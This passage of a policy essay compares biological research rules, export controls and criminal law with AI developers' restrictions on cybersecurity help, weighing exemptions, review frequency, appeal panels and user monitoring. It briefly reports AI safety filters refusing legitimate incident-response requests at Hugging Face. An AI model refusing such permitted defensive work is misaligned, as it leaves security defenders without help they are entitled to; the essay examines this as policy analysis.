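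Narrow lists have a serious weakness, though, because they omit dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A list of 15 agents can't include a virus discovered next year, and a list of known evasion techniques can't include a new one. This weakness is a reasonable argument for the current policy's risk-based approach. A developer could combine the two approaches by publishing a narrow list and sending unfamiliar cases to a reviewer, instead of blocking everything that resembles an item on the list.

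Explicit exemptions help only if people can tell in advance that they qualify. The 2017 Wassenaar exemptions mostly meet this condition, because a researcher usually knows whether the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw. The research policy's protection for medical countermeasures is less certain, because reviewers weigh that benefit against possible harm and a scientist may not know the answer until the review ends.

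AI developers already name incident response as acceptable work, but the refusals at Hugging Face show that naming it may not be enough. The filter that enforces a model's policy also has to apply the exemption. Developers could test this before each release by submitting logs from real break-ins and counting how many the filter blocks.

The wording should also avoid Wassenaar's original mistake of burdening private reports more than publication. A researcher who wants help describing a flaw to the software's maker should face fewer checks than one who wants a finished exploit to post online. The model can't verify where a report goes, but the AI developer could offer a channel that sends it directly to the software's maker.

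The 2026 research policy requires a review at least every four years. That would be far too slow for AI, because at the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete would double about ten times in four years. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a developer should probably review its restrictions every few months and whenever a rival releases a much stronger model.

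A developer can review its rules often without constantly changing them. The executive order set aside the 2024 policy before a replacement was ready, and scientists spent over a year without settled rules. Security researchers have complained about a similar problem with models whose limits seem to change daily. A developer could announce changes in advance and keep the old permissions until the new ones work, except when it discovers a serious danger.

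Someone also has to answer for borderline decisions. Under the US government's policy, a research institution whose work might produce a banned outcome has to appoint an official to certify its funding applications and a committee of at least five people, none with conflicts of interest, to examine the risks. The independent federal body has to publish an annual report on its recommendations. That would partly address Lipsitch's complaint that the public would learn too little about the research being evaluated under the 2024 policy.

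AI developers have less outside supervision. In August 2026, the US government finished a framework for testing models' hacking ability, but taking part is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Each developer interprets its own policy, runs the filter and hears the complaints. It could let an outside panel hear appeals from rejected applicants, and it could publish how often the panel overturns its decisions.

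A panel couldn't review individual requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer receives 100,000 borderline requests a day and each takes five minutes to judge. Judging them all would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. The panel would instead have to decide what a rule means, so that the developer can correct the filter for everyone.

### Where the comparisons fail

Someone with instructions for making a virus still has to obtain materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and governments can control some of these. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for AI developers, notes that controls on physical materials may affect the risk much more than a model does. A working exploit has no equivalent barrier, because an attacker can copy it for free and use it on thousands of machines the same day.

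A model's refusal can therefore matter more in cybersecurity than in biology, because attackers who get the model's help face fewer remaining obstacles. But this holds only for subskills that attackers can't easily get elsewhere, so the comparison alone can't show whether a restriction should be tighter or looser.

In 2004, the National Research Council thought that restricting physical access, as governments do with nuclear material, would be futile even in biology. It also warned that limits in one country would mostly impede that country's own research unless other countries adopted them. Software crosses borders even more easily, so the warning applies more strongly to a refusal by one American developer.

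Defenders against hacking also have less time to wait for a review than laboratory researchers do. The federal body aims to review an experiment within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency. A month's delay is tolerable for most laboratory projects. In the August attack on the print-management program, the agents broke into their first victim within hours, so a 30-day review would have been useless to the defenders. Developers therefore have to decide what defenders may do before an attack, or allow their requests and check them afterwards.

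The listed experiments are also rare. NIH says it funds almost 50,000 competitive grants, so even if all 40 suspended projects were its own, they would make up less than 0.1 per cent of that total. Most biologists can therefore ignore the list, although the losses still matter because a single project can lead to a treatment. Cyber defenders, by contrast, use offensive methods every day, and EU rules even require some banks to undergo realistic attacks.

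A model policy copied from the research rules would therefore burden a much larger share of honest users. Developers should expect exemptions in cybersecurity to serve much of the purpose that review boards serve in biology. The comparison works better for the few acts that defenders hardly ever need and that could cause comparable, irreversible harm, such as releasing a worm that nobody can stop or sabotaging a hospital's power supply.

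Export control is a better precedent for verified access, because its limits depend on who receives a product. However, an exporter can't watch what happens to the product after the sale, and may never learn that a customer resold it. A developer that runs its own model can watch how an approved user works and withdraw access within minutes. If it does this monitoring, it can take the risk of approving some customers whom a cautious exporter would reject. A company that releases an open-weight model is in the exporter's position, and knows even less about who has a copy.

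Intent is a good basis for criminal punishment because courts judge a person after the event, with evidence, witnesses and time to hear both sides. A model has only the user's own account to go on, so intent is a poor basis for refusals.

The law's requirement of permission is easier for AI developers to adopt, since a network's owner can confirm permission in advance. But the UK dispute shows that researchers sometimes have good reasons for lacking permission. A researcher who wants to look inside a criminal's server can't ask the criminal to sign a contract. A developer that required the owner's consent would have to refuse to help, even if Parliament later made the act lawful. It could still help the researcher analyse data that the police or a hosting company had already collected, which would preserve part of the benefit without having a model access someone else's machine.
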